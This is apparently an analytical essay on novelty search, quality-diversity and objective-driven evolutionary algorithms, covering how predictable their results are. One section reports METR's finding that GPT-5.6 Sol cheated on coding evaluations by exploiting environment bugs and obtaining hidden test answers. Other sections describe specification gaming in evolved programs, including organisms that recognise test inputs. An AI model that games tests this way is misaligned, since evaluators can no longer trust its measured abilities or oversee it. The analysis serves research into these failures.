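In the maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot stopped, which was a well-informed choice because the task was to reach a particular place. If they had recorded average speed instead, novelty search would have collected robots that drove unusually fast or slowly, and many might never have left the first corridor. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, largely favour the method, but they too say that describing behaviour often requires knowing which features are relevant to the task.

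In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011), Kistemaker and Whiteson analyse how performance depends on the behaviour function, which assigns a behaviour to each candidate's genetic code. They propose a quantity called descendant fitness probability, the probability that a candidate's descendants will reach a given fitness. Two robots may do equally badly now while one is much more likely to have successful descendants.

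A poor behaviour function can hide this difference. Gomes and colleagues call it "conflation" when clearly different behaviours get similar descriptions, which may stop the search from finding new solutions. This seems to be what went wrong in the maze test that recorded only each robot's distance from the goal.

Novelty search can also become less effective when behaviour is described in too much detail. This happened in one of the tasks that Gomes and colleagues studied, where a swarm of robots had to share a charging station so that each robot could use it regularly and alone. Some descriptions of the swarm's behaviour opened up too many possibilities for the search to work as well.

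Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, object that earlier studies had used problems with a limited number of "different" solutions. On a task with a much larger solution space, they found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. Gomes and colleagues describe the task as a deceptive box-pushing problem and report that a weighted sum of novelty and fitness did better than either score alone. So the deceptive objective still contained useful information, which selection for novelty alone did not use.

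Lehman and Stanley themselves tried adding more knowledge in a variant of novelty search published in 2010, in which a candidate must meet a minimal criterion before it can reproduce. According to Gomes and colleagues, this variant solved two mazes more consistently than ordinary novelty search or fitness-based evolution. But the designer has to choose the criterion carefully, and if nothing in the first population meets it, the search is effectively random.

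Defenders can reply that novelty search still requires less knowledge from the designer than the alternatives. Gomes and colleagues point out that a designer who rewards intermediate steps has to understand how each feature affects fitness and what order the features should evolve in. With novelty search, the designer only needs to know which features are relevant. In their experiments, novelty search found solutions about as good as fitness-based evolution did, even when the fitness function wasn't deceptive.

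This seems a fair reply. The criticism means that some of the credit for novelty search's successes belongs to the person who chose the behaviour space, though it doesn't show that the method performs badly. It also weakens the claim that the results are unforeseeable. A designer who knows enough to pick the relevant features can usually say in what respects the results will differ, even if she can't describe any particular result.

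### Novelty search as uniform sampling

Stéphane Doncieux and two colleagues hypothesised in 2019 that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform sampling of the behaviour space (cited in Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024, *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*). Regions of equal size would then get about equally many candidates, whether or not they contain anything useful.

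This wouldn't make novelty search the same as trying random networks. Random networks probably leave most robots stuck near the start, so they wouldn't spread the stopping places evenly over the maze. On the hard map, novelty search also did far better than a program that picked parents at random.

But covering a behaviour space evenly takes more evaluations as the space grows. Suppose the designer divides each feature into ten intervals and can run 250,000 evaluations. With two features there are 100 cells, and uniform sampling puts about 2,500 candidates in each. With six features there are a million cells, and more than three quarters of them get none. If the solutions are in one small region, nearly all the samples will fall outside it.

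The hypothesis concerns the long run, though, and a real search may stop long before it has covered the space evenly. Novelty search still solved the maze when Lehman and Stanley described each robot's route with 400 numbers, although sampling all the possible descriptions uniformly would have been hopeless. Presumably the robots could produce only a tiny fraction of those descriptions.

If the hypothesis is right, some forecasts become easier. A designer who knew which parts of a maze the robots could reach would know roughly how their stopping places would be distributed after a very long run. A room with a tenth of the reachable floor would get about a tenth of the stops. She still couldn't predict which networks' robots would stop there, or which of those networks would lead to something better.

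Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, compared novelty search with random sampling. They simulated swarms of 24 robots, each with two wheels and one sensor that detected whether another robot was straight ahead. Each robot followed one of two controllers, so nine numbers defined a swarm: eight wheel speeds and the proportion of robots that used each controller. Even with rounded values, this allowed about 189 billion swarms.

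Novelty search and the random method each tried 5,000 swarms. A clustering program sorted each collection into 20 groups, and a person looked at one typical swarm from each group and counted the distinct, interesting behaviours. These included a "snake" of robots chasing others and a ring of robots fencing in a group that was trying to escape.

The researchers tried three ways of describing behaviour. One used hand-crafted features such as average speed and scatter, another used a neural network trained on pictures of swarms, and the third used ResNet18, an off-the-shelf network trained to classify ordinary images. The table gives the range of average counts across six versions of each comparison, with three trials per version.

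| Description of behaviour | Novelty search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted features | 7.67 to 8.67 | 5.67 to 7.33 |
| Network trained on swarms | 6.67 to 8.00 | 6.33 to 8.00 |
| ResNet18 | 4.00 to 5.67 | 7.00 to 8.67 |

With ResNet18, random sampling beat novelty search every time. The person judging the typical swarms found about two thirds of those from novelty search uninteresting, compared with 27% of those from random sampling. Mattson and colleagues suspect that novelty search spent much of its time on swarms that differed in the network's output but looked alike to a human. ResNet18 worked well enough for sorting a random collection, so the problem seems to have come from using it to guide the search.

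These results are strong evidence that the behaviour space matters, but weaker evidence that novelty search is no better than sampling. There were only three trials, and the clustering may have hidden rare discoveries. When the researchers instead looked at the three most novel swarms in each of 50 generations, they found an average of 16.66 interesting behaviours, 38.8% more than in 150 random swarms. They decided which behaviours were interesting, so other people might have counted differently.

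### Splitting the objective into parts

*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) splits the objective into parts and lets the program use them in random order, so no one has to work out the right sequence of intermediate steps.

Their method relies on lexicase selection, which picks each parent as follows:

1. The program shuffles the list of partial objectives.
2. It keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first one.
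3. Among those, it keeps the best on the next one, and so on until one candidate is left or the list runs out.
4. It shuffles the list again before picking another parent.

One of their test problems was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. The ordinary objective is the number of squares visited before the knight leaves the board or returns to a square. This is deceptive because a path that visits 63 squares may be very different from any path that visits all 64. Boldi and colleagues split the board into regions and counted the squares visited in each. Here is an invented example with four regions of 16 squares:

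| Path | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 36 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 40 |

A program that always picked the highest total would choose A every time. With lexicase selection, B wins whenever region 1 comes first in the shuffled list, and C wins whenever region 3 does. If region 4 comes first, A and C are tied and the next region decides between them. Over many selections, A becomes a parent 5 times in 12, C 4 times and B 3 times. Lexicase selection therefore keeps paths that are very good in one part of the board, although nobody programmed it to keep a variety.

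Boldi and colleagues compared versions with 1, 4, 16 and 64 objectives against MAP-Elites, which used the knight's final square as the behaviour. They gave all the methods the same number of evaluations and ran each ten times. With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer paths than MAP-Elites. It also had a higher QD-score, which is the sum of the scores of the best candidates in all the cells. This is surprising because MAP-Elites works directly to fill its cells with good candidates, whereas lexicase selection makes no use of the cells. (The researchers built a grid for it only to measure its results.)

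They also used a maze in which the robot's objective was to get closer to the goal, as in Lehman and Stanley's experiment. To split this objective, they divided the maze into regions and added up the robot's progress in each. With a single objective, lexicase selection got stuck. Every version with several objectives reached the goal. MAP-Elites also reached it, but more slowly and again with a lower QD-score.

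A critic could object that dividing the maze by place gives the program much the same information as a behaviour space made of places. Boldi and colleagues tested this by dividing each robot's run by time instead, for instance into quarters. Dividing by time required no map and was still competitive with dividing by place on the deceptive maze. This result is probably the strongest evidence in the study, because almost any task that unfolds in steps can be divided by time.

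Boldi and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity methods generally explored better when exploration was itself the aim. In another version of the maze, robots had to reach as many places as possible while using little energy. The energy objective isn't deceptive, since a robot gets a perfect score by standing still. Even here, though, lexicase selection with 64 regions had a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites. But its exploration depended on how they split the objective, and they warn that it may explore poorly if the split is unrelated to the features of interest.

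So a deceptive objective isn't necessarily a reason to abandon objectives. The study ends with advice for people with high goals: "decompose them and work towards each component, in a potentially random order." This may not work for the ambitious goals that Stanley and Lehman have in mind. Progress through a maze is easy to measure at every moment, but it isn't obvious how anyone in 1850 could have measured partial progress towards inventing a computer.

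The study also doesn't contradict most of the prediction claim. A designer who selects for a complete knight's tour knows what a successful result must do, but there are trillions of such tours and she can't predict which one the program will find. She also can't predict whether its ancestors will be good in the corners or the middle of the board, because that depends on the shuffles and mutations.

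### Small improvements in language-model search

In some recent evolutionary searches, a large language model writes the new candidates, and the program doesn't rely on random mutation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, studied what distinguishes the models that do this well. They compared 15 language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on eight tasks:

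- finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities
- writing instructions that help another model summarise dialogue or simplify text
- finding equations for two oscillating systems
- writing rules for packing items into as few bins as possible, on two sets of data

The researchers ran each model twice on every task, for 30 generations per run, which produced about 72,000 candidates in total. The program picked parents from the best fifth of the population and gave them to the model, with their scores, to improve on. The researchers measured each new candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier one. They also counted breakthroughs, meaning improvements on the best score so far, however small.

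Average novelty and first-generation novelty both had almost no relation to the final score. The breakthrough rate was the strongest predictor. It explained about twice as much of the variation between runs as the models' ability to solve the tasks without any search.

That is partly to be expected, because a run that keeps improving its best score will tend to finish with a good one. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a related, somewhat more informative measure, how often a model's candidates improved on the parents it had seen, along with how far the candidates differed from those parents. A statistical model based on initial ability and distance from the parents explained 20% of the variation in final scores, with larger distances associated with worse results. Adding the rate of improvement raised the share explained to 37%, and the effect of distance disappeared. So large changes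 seem to have hurt mainly because they were less likely to be improvements.

The researchers also ran searches in which a model that was worse at refining candidates wrote some of them. They chose pairs of models with similar initial ability. As the weaker refiner's share of the candidates rose, results got steadily worse on the 60-city routes and one of the bin-packing tasks. The effect was less consistent on writing instructions for summaries. This is better evidence of cause than the correlations, although swapping models may have changed other things.

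Novelty made a breakthrough more likely when the candidates in a generation were close together, but not when they were scattered. This is much more consistent with a search that makes unusual changes to something already good than with one that looks for novelty everywhere.

The study is a reason not to assume that more novelty improves performance, but it didn't test novelty search. The program always selected for the objective, so a strange candidate with a poor score had little chance of becoming a parent, however useful its descendants might have been. Stanley and Lehman would expect novelty to be wasted in such a program. They also accept objectives for modest goals, and several of these tasks have scores that reward small improvements.

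A model's initial ability can help forecasters predict its final score, because the two are correlated and initial ability can be measured before the search. Early success is a less reliable predictor. DeepSeek-V3 had the best average score after the first generation, at 56.9 out of 100, but finished at 75.3. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model started at 51.0 and finished first at 81.6. The breakthrough rate over a whole run can't be used to predict that run, because it isn't known until the run is over.

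### Proofs that diversity can help

Experimental results can always depend on the choice of task or settings. Qian and colleagues instead proved mathematically that MAP-Elites can have a large advantage over an ordinary algorithm that selects only for the objective. They gave both algorithms the same mutation rule and made the ordinary algorithm's population as large as the number of cells in the MAP-Elites grid. But the ordinary algorithm had no cells, so a new candidate replaced the worst member of the whole population if the candidate was better.

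One of the two problems they considered is set cover. Given a list of elements and a collection of sets, each with a cost, the aim is to choose sets that together include every element at the lowest total cost. In the ten-element version of their difficult example, one set contains all ten elements and costs 2,048, while ten other sets contain one element each and cost 1 apiece. The best solution is to choose the ten small sets, for a total cost of 10.

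The ordinary algorithm can get stuck on a solution containing only the expensive set. Dropping that set leaves elements uncovered, which the objective penalizes heavily, and adding a few small sets only raises the cost. To escape, it must drop the expensive set and add all ten small ones in a single mutation. When each of the 11 choices changes with probability 1/11, this happens about once in 285 billion attempts.

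MAP-Elites can build a solution by adding one small set at a time if its cells correspond to the number of elements covered. It keeps the lowest-weight solution for each number, starting from zero. Every solution before the last is incomplete and would lose to the high-weight set if they competed directly. These incomplete solutions are stepping stones in Stanley and Lehman's sense.

For set cover in general, Qian and colleagues proved that MAP-Elites finds a solution whose cost is at most ln *m* + 1 times the minimum, where *m* is the number of elements. Its expected time to do so grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest costs. On examples like the one above, the ordinary algorithm's expected time to improve on the trap is exponential. Their proof of this relies on a rare starting solution that leads to an extremely long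 wait and so raises the average, which doesn't by itself show that a typical run is slow. In this example a typical run probably is slow, since about half of all random starting solutions include the expensive set.

The other problem is choosing a limited number of items, such as sensor locations, when each addition brings diminishing returns. If the returns never increase, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value in polynomial expected time. In some cases, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential expected time to get much beyond half of the best possible value.

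Dang, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem*, list earlier proofs for the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable load within a weight limit) and for minimum spanning trees (the shortest networks that connect a set of points). They add a proof for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places on a map. Each pair has its own cell, and a short route can be extended into a longer one. For *n* places, the time is at most of order *n*⁴ if the program only mutates routes, and the bound falls to order *n*³ log *n* if it also joins compatible routes end to end. Standard algorithms already solve this problem efficiently, and Dang and colleagues aren't trying to beat them.

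These proofs show that a separate search for diversity can sometimes help with an objective, but not that novelty is better than well-chosen objectives. MAP-Elites uses an objective in every cell, and in each proof the behaviour space suits the structure of the problem. For instance, counting the covered elements lets MAP-Elites work like a well-known method that adds the best-value set at each step. Qian and colleagues also note that a multi-objective algorithm called GSEMO, which treats features such as the number of covered elements as extra objectives, has matched the known results for MAP-Elites so far. This supports Boldi and colleagues' view that several objectives can replace an explicit search for diversity.

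The proofs also count against any general claim that stepping stones can't be foreseen. For the shortest routes, a designer can predict before the run which kinds of candidate will lead to which others and how long the search will probably take. She can also use a standard algorithm to calculate the length of the best route in every cell. She can do this because she understands the problem very well. Stanley and Lehman can reply that nobody understands an ambitious problem this way, but then the unpredictability comes from our ignorance of the problem rather than from the lack of an objective.

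## Unexpected solutions from search that does have an objective

If designers fail to predict a search because they don't understand the problem well enough, then a search with an objective should surprise them too, and it often does. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of evolutionary programs that surprised their designers. Stanley is one of its many co-authors, yet most of the programs used an explicit score for selection. The paper suggests that surprise may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems". If so, surprise comes from powerful search in general and doesn't depend on dropping the objective.

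Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and they stress that it is subjective. The experimenters in the stories were wrong about different things, which affects whether a better forecaster could have predicted the outcomes more accurately.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

One of the researchers, Krcah, bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, but also a few tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new winners scored nearly ten times better than before. Each was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head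 first, so the foot swung high into the air without any jump.

Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises people. Another of their examples is GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it. GenProg scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg's "repaired" program passed by always returning an empty list, which is never out of order.

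In these cases the designers correctly expected the score to rise, but they were wrong to infer the behaviour from the score. The pole trick is easy to understand once explained, but Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes such results look more predictable than they were, and Krcah didn't foresee the second loophole even after seeing the first.

### Bugs in the simulator

Other surprises come from faults in the simulated world. The developers of NERO, a video game in which players train robots, intended players to put up walls so that their robots would learn to go round them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls, because of a little-known fault in the game engine.

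In 1997 an engineer named Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator treated zero force as a perfectly gentle landing, so it gave the top score to landings that would have destroyed the aircraft.

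Bugs like these are hard to foresee but predictable in principle, since anyone can read the faulty code before the run. They also have little to do with whether the search has an objective. Novelty search would probably have kept the wall-climbing robots too, because they would have reached places where no robot had stopped before.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Thompson (1996) ran every candidate circuit on a real chip in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, so there was no simulator that could have a bug. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits specified each circuit.

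The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of a tone lasts up to about 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up its output voltage during each burst. The score was

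fitness = (1/10) × |*k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that only passed its input to its output would score zero. Without this adjustment, small measurement effects made that useless circuit a local optimum that the search never escaped. An earlier score, based only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed. So Thompson needed considerable knowledge of the task to write a score that worked.

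The best of the 50 random circuits in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220 the best circuit was roughly copying its input. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 2,800 it was low for that tone and high for the other. This reversal did not affect the score, because either tone could be the one that produced the high voltage. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

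Thompson then fixed cells at constant values and found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit work much worse. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

Lehman and colleagues say that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. But in Thompson's own tests, it worked perfectly over the whole 10-degree range that the population had been exposed to, and became slightly unreliable at 23.5°C and 43°C. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. A further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

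Thompson knew from the objective what a successful circuit would do. To predict how it would work, he would have needed equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of material in the system, which he considered impractical. Running a copy of the program wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the scores came from measuring a particular chip. A second chip would have given slightly different readings, and the two runs would probably have diverged, whereas a copy of the maze search gives identical results. In this respect Thompson's search is harder to predict than novelty search in a maze, even though only Thompson's had a clear objective.

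### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an even stranger result. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, in this case 25 kHz. He used ten transistors joined by programmable switches, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to work with. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if the signal was just noise:

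fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ/*f*ₘₐₓ) × (*f*ₜ − |*f*ₜ − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*ₜ the target frequency and *k* a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency gives a higher score to outputs with a steadier frequency. At 60 Hz or below, the score depended only on *a*.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough to pass for oscillation during the two milliseconds of sampling. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. Some of the real oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

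The loophole came from the term *a*, which Layzell had added to reward an early step. Breaking a goal into parts can make a search more successful, as Boldi and colleagues found, but it also gives the program more scores it may satisfy in unwanted ways.

Someone who studied the formula could have predicted that some circuits would amplify noise, but to predict a radio she would have had to think of the computers in the room as transmitters. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation couldn't have produced a new kind of sensor like this, because its programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences can reach the circuit. Longo and colleagues' claim that nobody can list the relevant possibilities is therefore more persuasive for physical experiments than for closed simulations. A program could have listed every setting of Layzell's switches, but that list would have left out influences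 from outside the circuit, such as the soldering iron.

### Valid solutions that seemed impossible

Sometimes a program surprises its designers by doing exactly what they asked when they thought it was impossible. One team used MAP-Elites to collect ways of walking for a simulated six-legged robot, sorting them into a grid by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell for 0% contact on all six feet would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

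Designers can sometimes prove that a cell must stay empty, as with the *Super Mario Bros* scenes in which a kill required a jump. The team's assumption about the feet was less safe than it sounds, because it depended on the unstated premise that a robot can only walk on its feet.

Another surprise might have been easier to foresee. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would arrive at the textbook design, which steers towards the light with small corrections. Many of the robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops. The researchers later found that an extremely large share of the possible candidates spin, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance and makes up a tiny share. If they had tested a random sample of candidates before the run, they might have predicted the loops.

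The elbow-walking robot is weaker evidence that objectives produce surprises, because MAP-Elites kept it for being unusual as well as for its speed. In another of the stories, also from MAP-Elites, a robot arm forced open its disabled gripper by hitting a box with it.

### Unintended solutions by language models

Similar problems now affect the testing of large language models. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

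METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same standard set-up. In some cases the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

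| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out, for instance, removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

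Before this, measured time horizons had followed a fairly regular trend. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and called this on-trend. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used the long-term trend and other benchmarks to judge that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. So a forecaster might predict a model's general level of ability quite well without knowing what tricks it will use in a test, but predicting its score also requires agreement on whether the tricks count.

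The comparison with Krcah's creatures is imperfect because Krcah selected creatures by the score they exploited, whereas METR was testing a finished model. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The result is good evidence that capable systems can satisfy a test in unintended ways, but weaker evidence of how the search that trained the model produced this behaviour.

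### Discoveries by AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has produced results that are both unexpected and correct. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator supplied by the user scores them, and the model then rewrites the better ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system also preserves variety, using MAP-Elites or dividing the programs into separate populations. It is therefore not a pure case of search for an objective.

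Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, improved on it for several, and fell short in some cases. The researchers found some of the most exciting results when they asked for a program that solved a problem at every size and scored it on a range of sizes. One such construction inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, a mathematician on the team. Another was general enough for a second AI system to prove it correct and a third to turn the proof into a form a computer could check.

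Specification gaming is less of a danger when the evaluator can check the desired property directly. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar method to search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. A grid that has more ones than the previous record and none of those patterns is a success, however odd it looks. The researchers know before the search what a successful grid will achieve, though they can't predict where its ones will be.

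Writing such an evaluator may still be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions, but Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. Perhaps their problems were easier to state precisely from the start.

A rising score can also mislead when the evaluator tests only part of what the designer wants. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Some tasks came from programming contests, where the search used a public score and the organisers had a separate, private set of tests. When the researchers rescored the best programs on the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the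 public gains didn't carry over. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

The study also found that much of what happens in these runs is mundane. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. So a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the program contains a new idea. Someone who had seen these figures could reasonably forecast what the next run would consist of, but not the rare edit that would produce its best result.

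### Whether knowing the objective helps

A designer who selects for an objective knows which score the program is meant to raise, but can't be sure it will rise very far. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when small changes can steadily improve a smooth score, and sometimes does poorly otherwise.

How much she can predict about the result from this depends on how well the score matches her intention. For the grids of zeros and ones, the two match almost perfectly, so she can predict the most important property of a successful result. Novelty search would not guarantee that property. For Krcah's jumpers, the score and the intention matched badly, and the objective led to a confident but wrong forecast.

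An objective also helps a designer look for loopholes, because she can ask what would be the easiest way to raise the score. Lehman and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial thinking, and say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get surprised. The question is much less useful with novelty search, because any bug that leads to new behaviour may get a candidate selected to reproduce.

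But designers who know what will increase can't always predict how. Charles Ofria, one of the contributors to the collection, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his program tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The population's reproduction rate stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received the test's inputs. Ofria replaced these inputs with random ones like those in the main environment. Performing certain tasks sped up the organisms' reproduction, and they now evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by comparing each organism's reproduction rate with those of its ancestors while the main program was running.

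Stories like this show that surprises happen in searches with objectives, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the runs that went as expected. In Layzell's experiment, ten of 20 runs produced successful oscillators, but Bird and Layzell don't say how many of the other runs produced radios. Surprises may be more common than published papers suggest, since researchers usually fix the bug and report only the final experiment.

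The collection also can't show whether searches with objectives surprise people more or less often than novelty search does. Engineers usually select for an objective, so most of the stories would probably involve one even if novelty search were more surprising per run. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised, but that would depend on the researchers' own reports. It would be more informative to have designers write down their predictions before running both kinds of search on the same task, and then count how many came true.

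## Limits set by computing resources and environment

Before a run, a designer can write down some predictions that hold whatever the search selects for. Every search, whether for novelty or for an objective, runs for a limited time on a machine with limited memory, in a world with limited room for variety. The designer can state some of these limits exactly.

### How much complexity a run can add

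Suppose somebody wants to describe the state of a deterministic program after *t* steps, and the program receives no input while it runs. She can write down the rule *S*, the environment *E*, the initial state *M*₀ and the number *t*, then add a short instruction to run the rule for *t* steps and print the result. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

*K*(*M*ₜ) ≤ *K*(*S*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*M*₀) + *K*(*t*) + a constant

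where *K* is description complexity. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use this inequality in their work on undecidability. The first three terms don't change during the run, so only *t* can add anything.

Writing *t* in binary takes about log₂ *t* digits, or 60 for 10¹⁸ steps. The description also has to show where the number ends, which takes another 13 bits in a standard encoding. A run of 10¹⁸ steps can therefore add about 73 bits, apart from the constant. That is less than a computer normally uses to store ten letters of text. Doubling the run's length adds roughly one more bit.

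Hernández-Orozco and colleagues anticipate the objection that such slow growth hardly matters. They answer that one second in the modelled system may correspond to an exponential number of steps in the model. That could matter to somebody simulating nature, but it doesn't help a designer counting her own computer's steps. If a machine performed 10¹⁸ steps every second for a year, the total number of steps would be only 85 binary digits long.

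The search can still produce impressive results, because a short program can have a very elaborate output. The winning network in the maze, for example, can be described as "the first network to reach the goal when this code runs with this starting number". Its weights may look patternless, but this description is hardly longer than the code. Similarly, if AlphaZero trained on one computer with computer-generated random numbers, the rules of Go, the learning program and the starting number would describe a player that no human can beat.

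The inequality also doesn't show which states a run will reach. The program that prints every string in order will eventually print any solution that can be written down, but it needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to reach a typical string of a million bits. By then, *t* takes a million bits to write. A program can visit at most 10¹⁸ states in 10¹⁸ steps, which is a tiny fraction of the possible states, but the visited states could include excellent designs.

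The description must also include any outside input the program reads, such as measurements, people's choices, or random numbers from a physical source like electrical noise. A search that reads a billion random bits can reach states about a billion bits more complex than it otherwise could. Most of this extra complexity may be useless, though selection can keep the few random changes that help. The bound is therefore tight only for a program that takes no outside input, and even then it limits the length of the description, not the quality of the result.

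### Finite worlds that repeat

A closed, deterministic computer with *n* bits of memory must halt or start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) asked how one part of a finite world could keep changing for longer than it could on its own. They simulated rows of three to seven cells, each on or off. At every step, one of 256 possible rules determined each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under any one rule, a row of seven cells must repeat within 2⁷, or 128, steps.

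The researchers then let the rule itself change during the run. In one version, the new rule depended only on a second row of cells, which they called the environment. In another, random noise flipped parts of the rule. In a third, the new rule depended on the environment and on the row's own state and current rule. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that outlasted the limit for an isolated row and followed a path that no fixed rule would produce.

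| Cells in the row | Environment only | Noise | Environment and the row itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.47 | 7.42 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 10.43 | 2.76 | 3.41 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.00047 | 1.06 |

The first two methods worked much less often in longer rows. The last method's success rate depended on the size of the environment. For rows of seven cells, it rose from zero when the environment was about half as wide as the row to 5.34% when the environment was two and a half times as wide.

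Adams and colleagues call these runs open-ended, but the whole system is finite. Its state takes 29 bits to describe: seven for the row's cells, eight for the rule that updates them and 14 for the environment's cells. The row and its environment must therefore repeat together within about 537 million steps. The row outlasts its own limit only by drawing variety from a larger environment, so anyone estimating how long a search can keep producing new results should look at the search's environment.

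### How long it takes to find something

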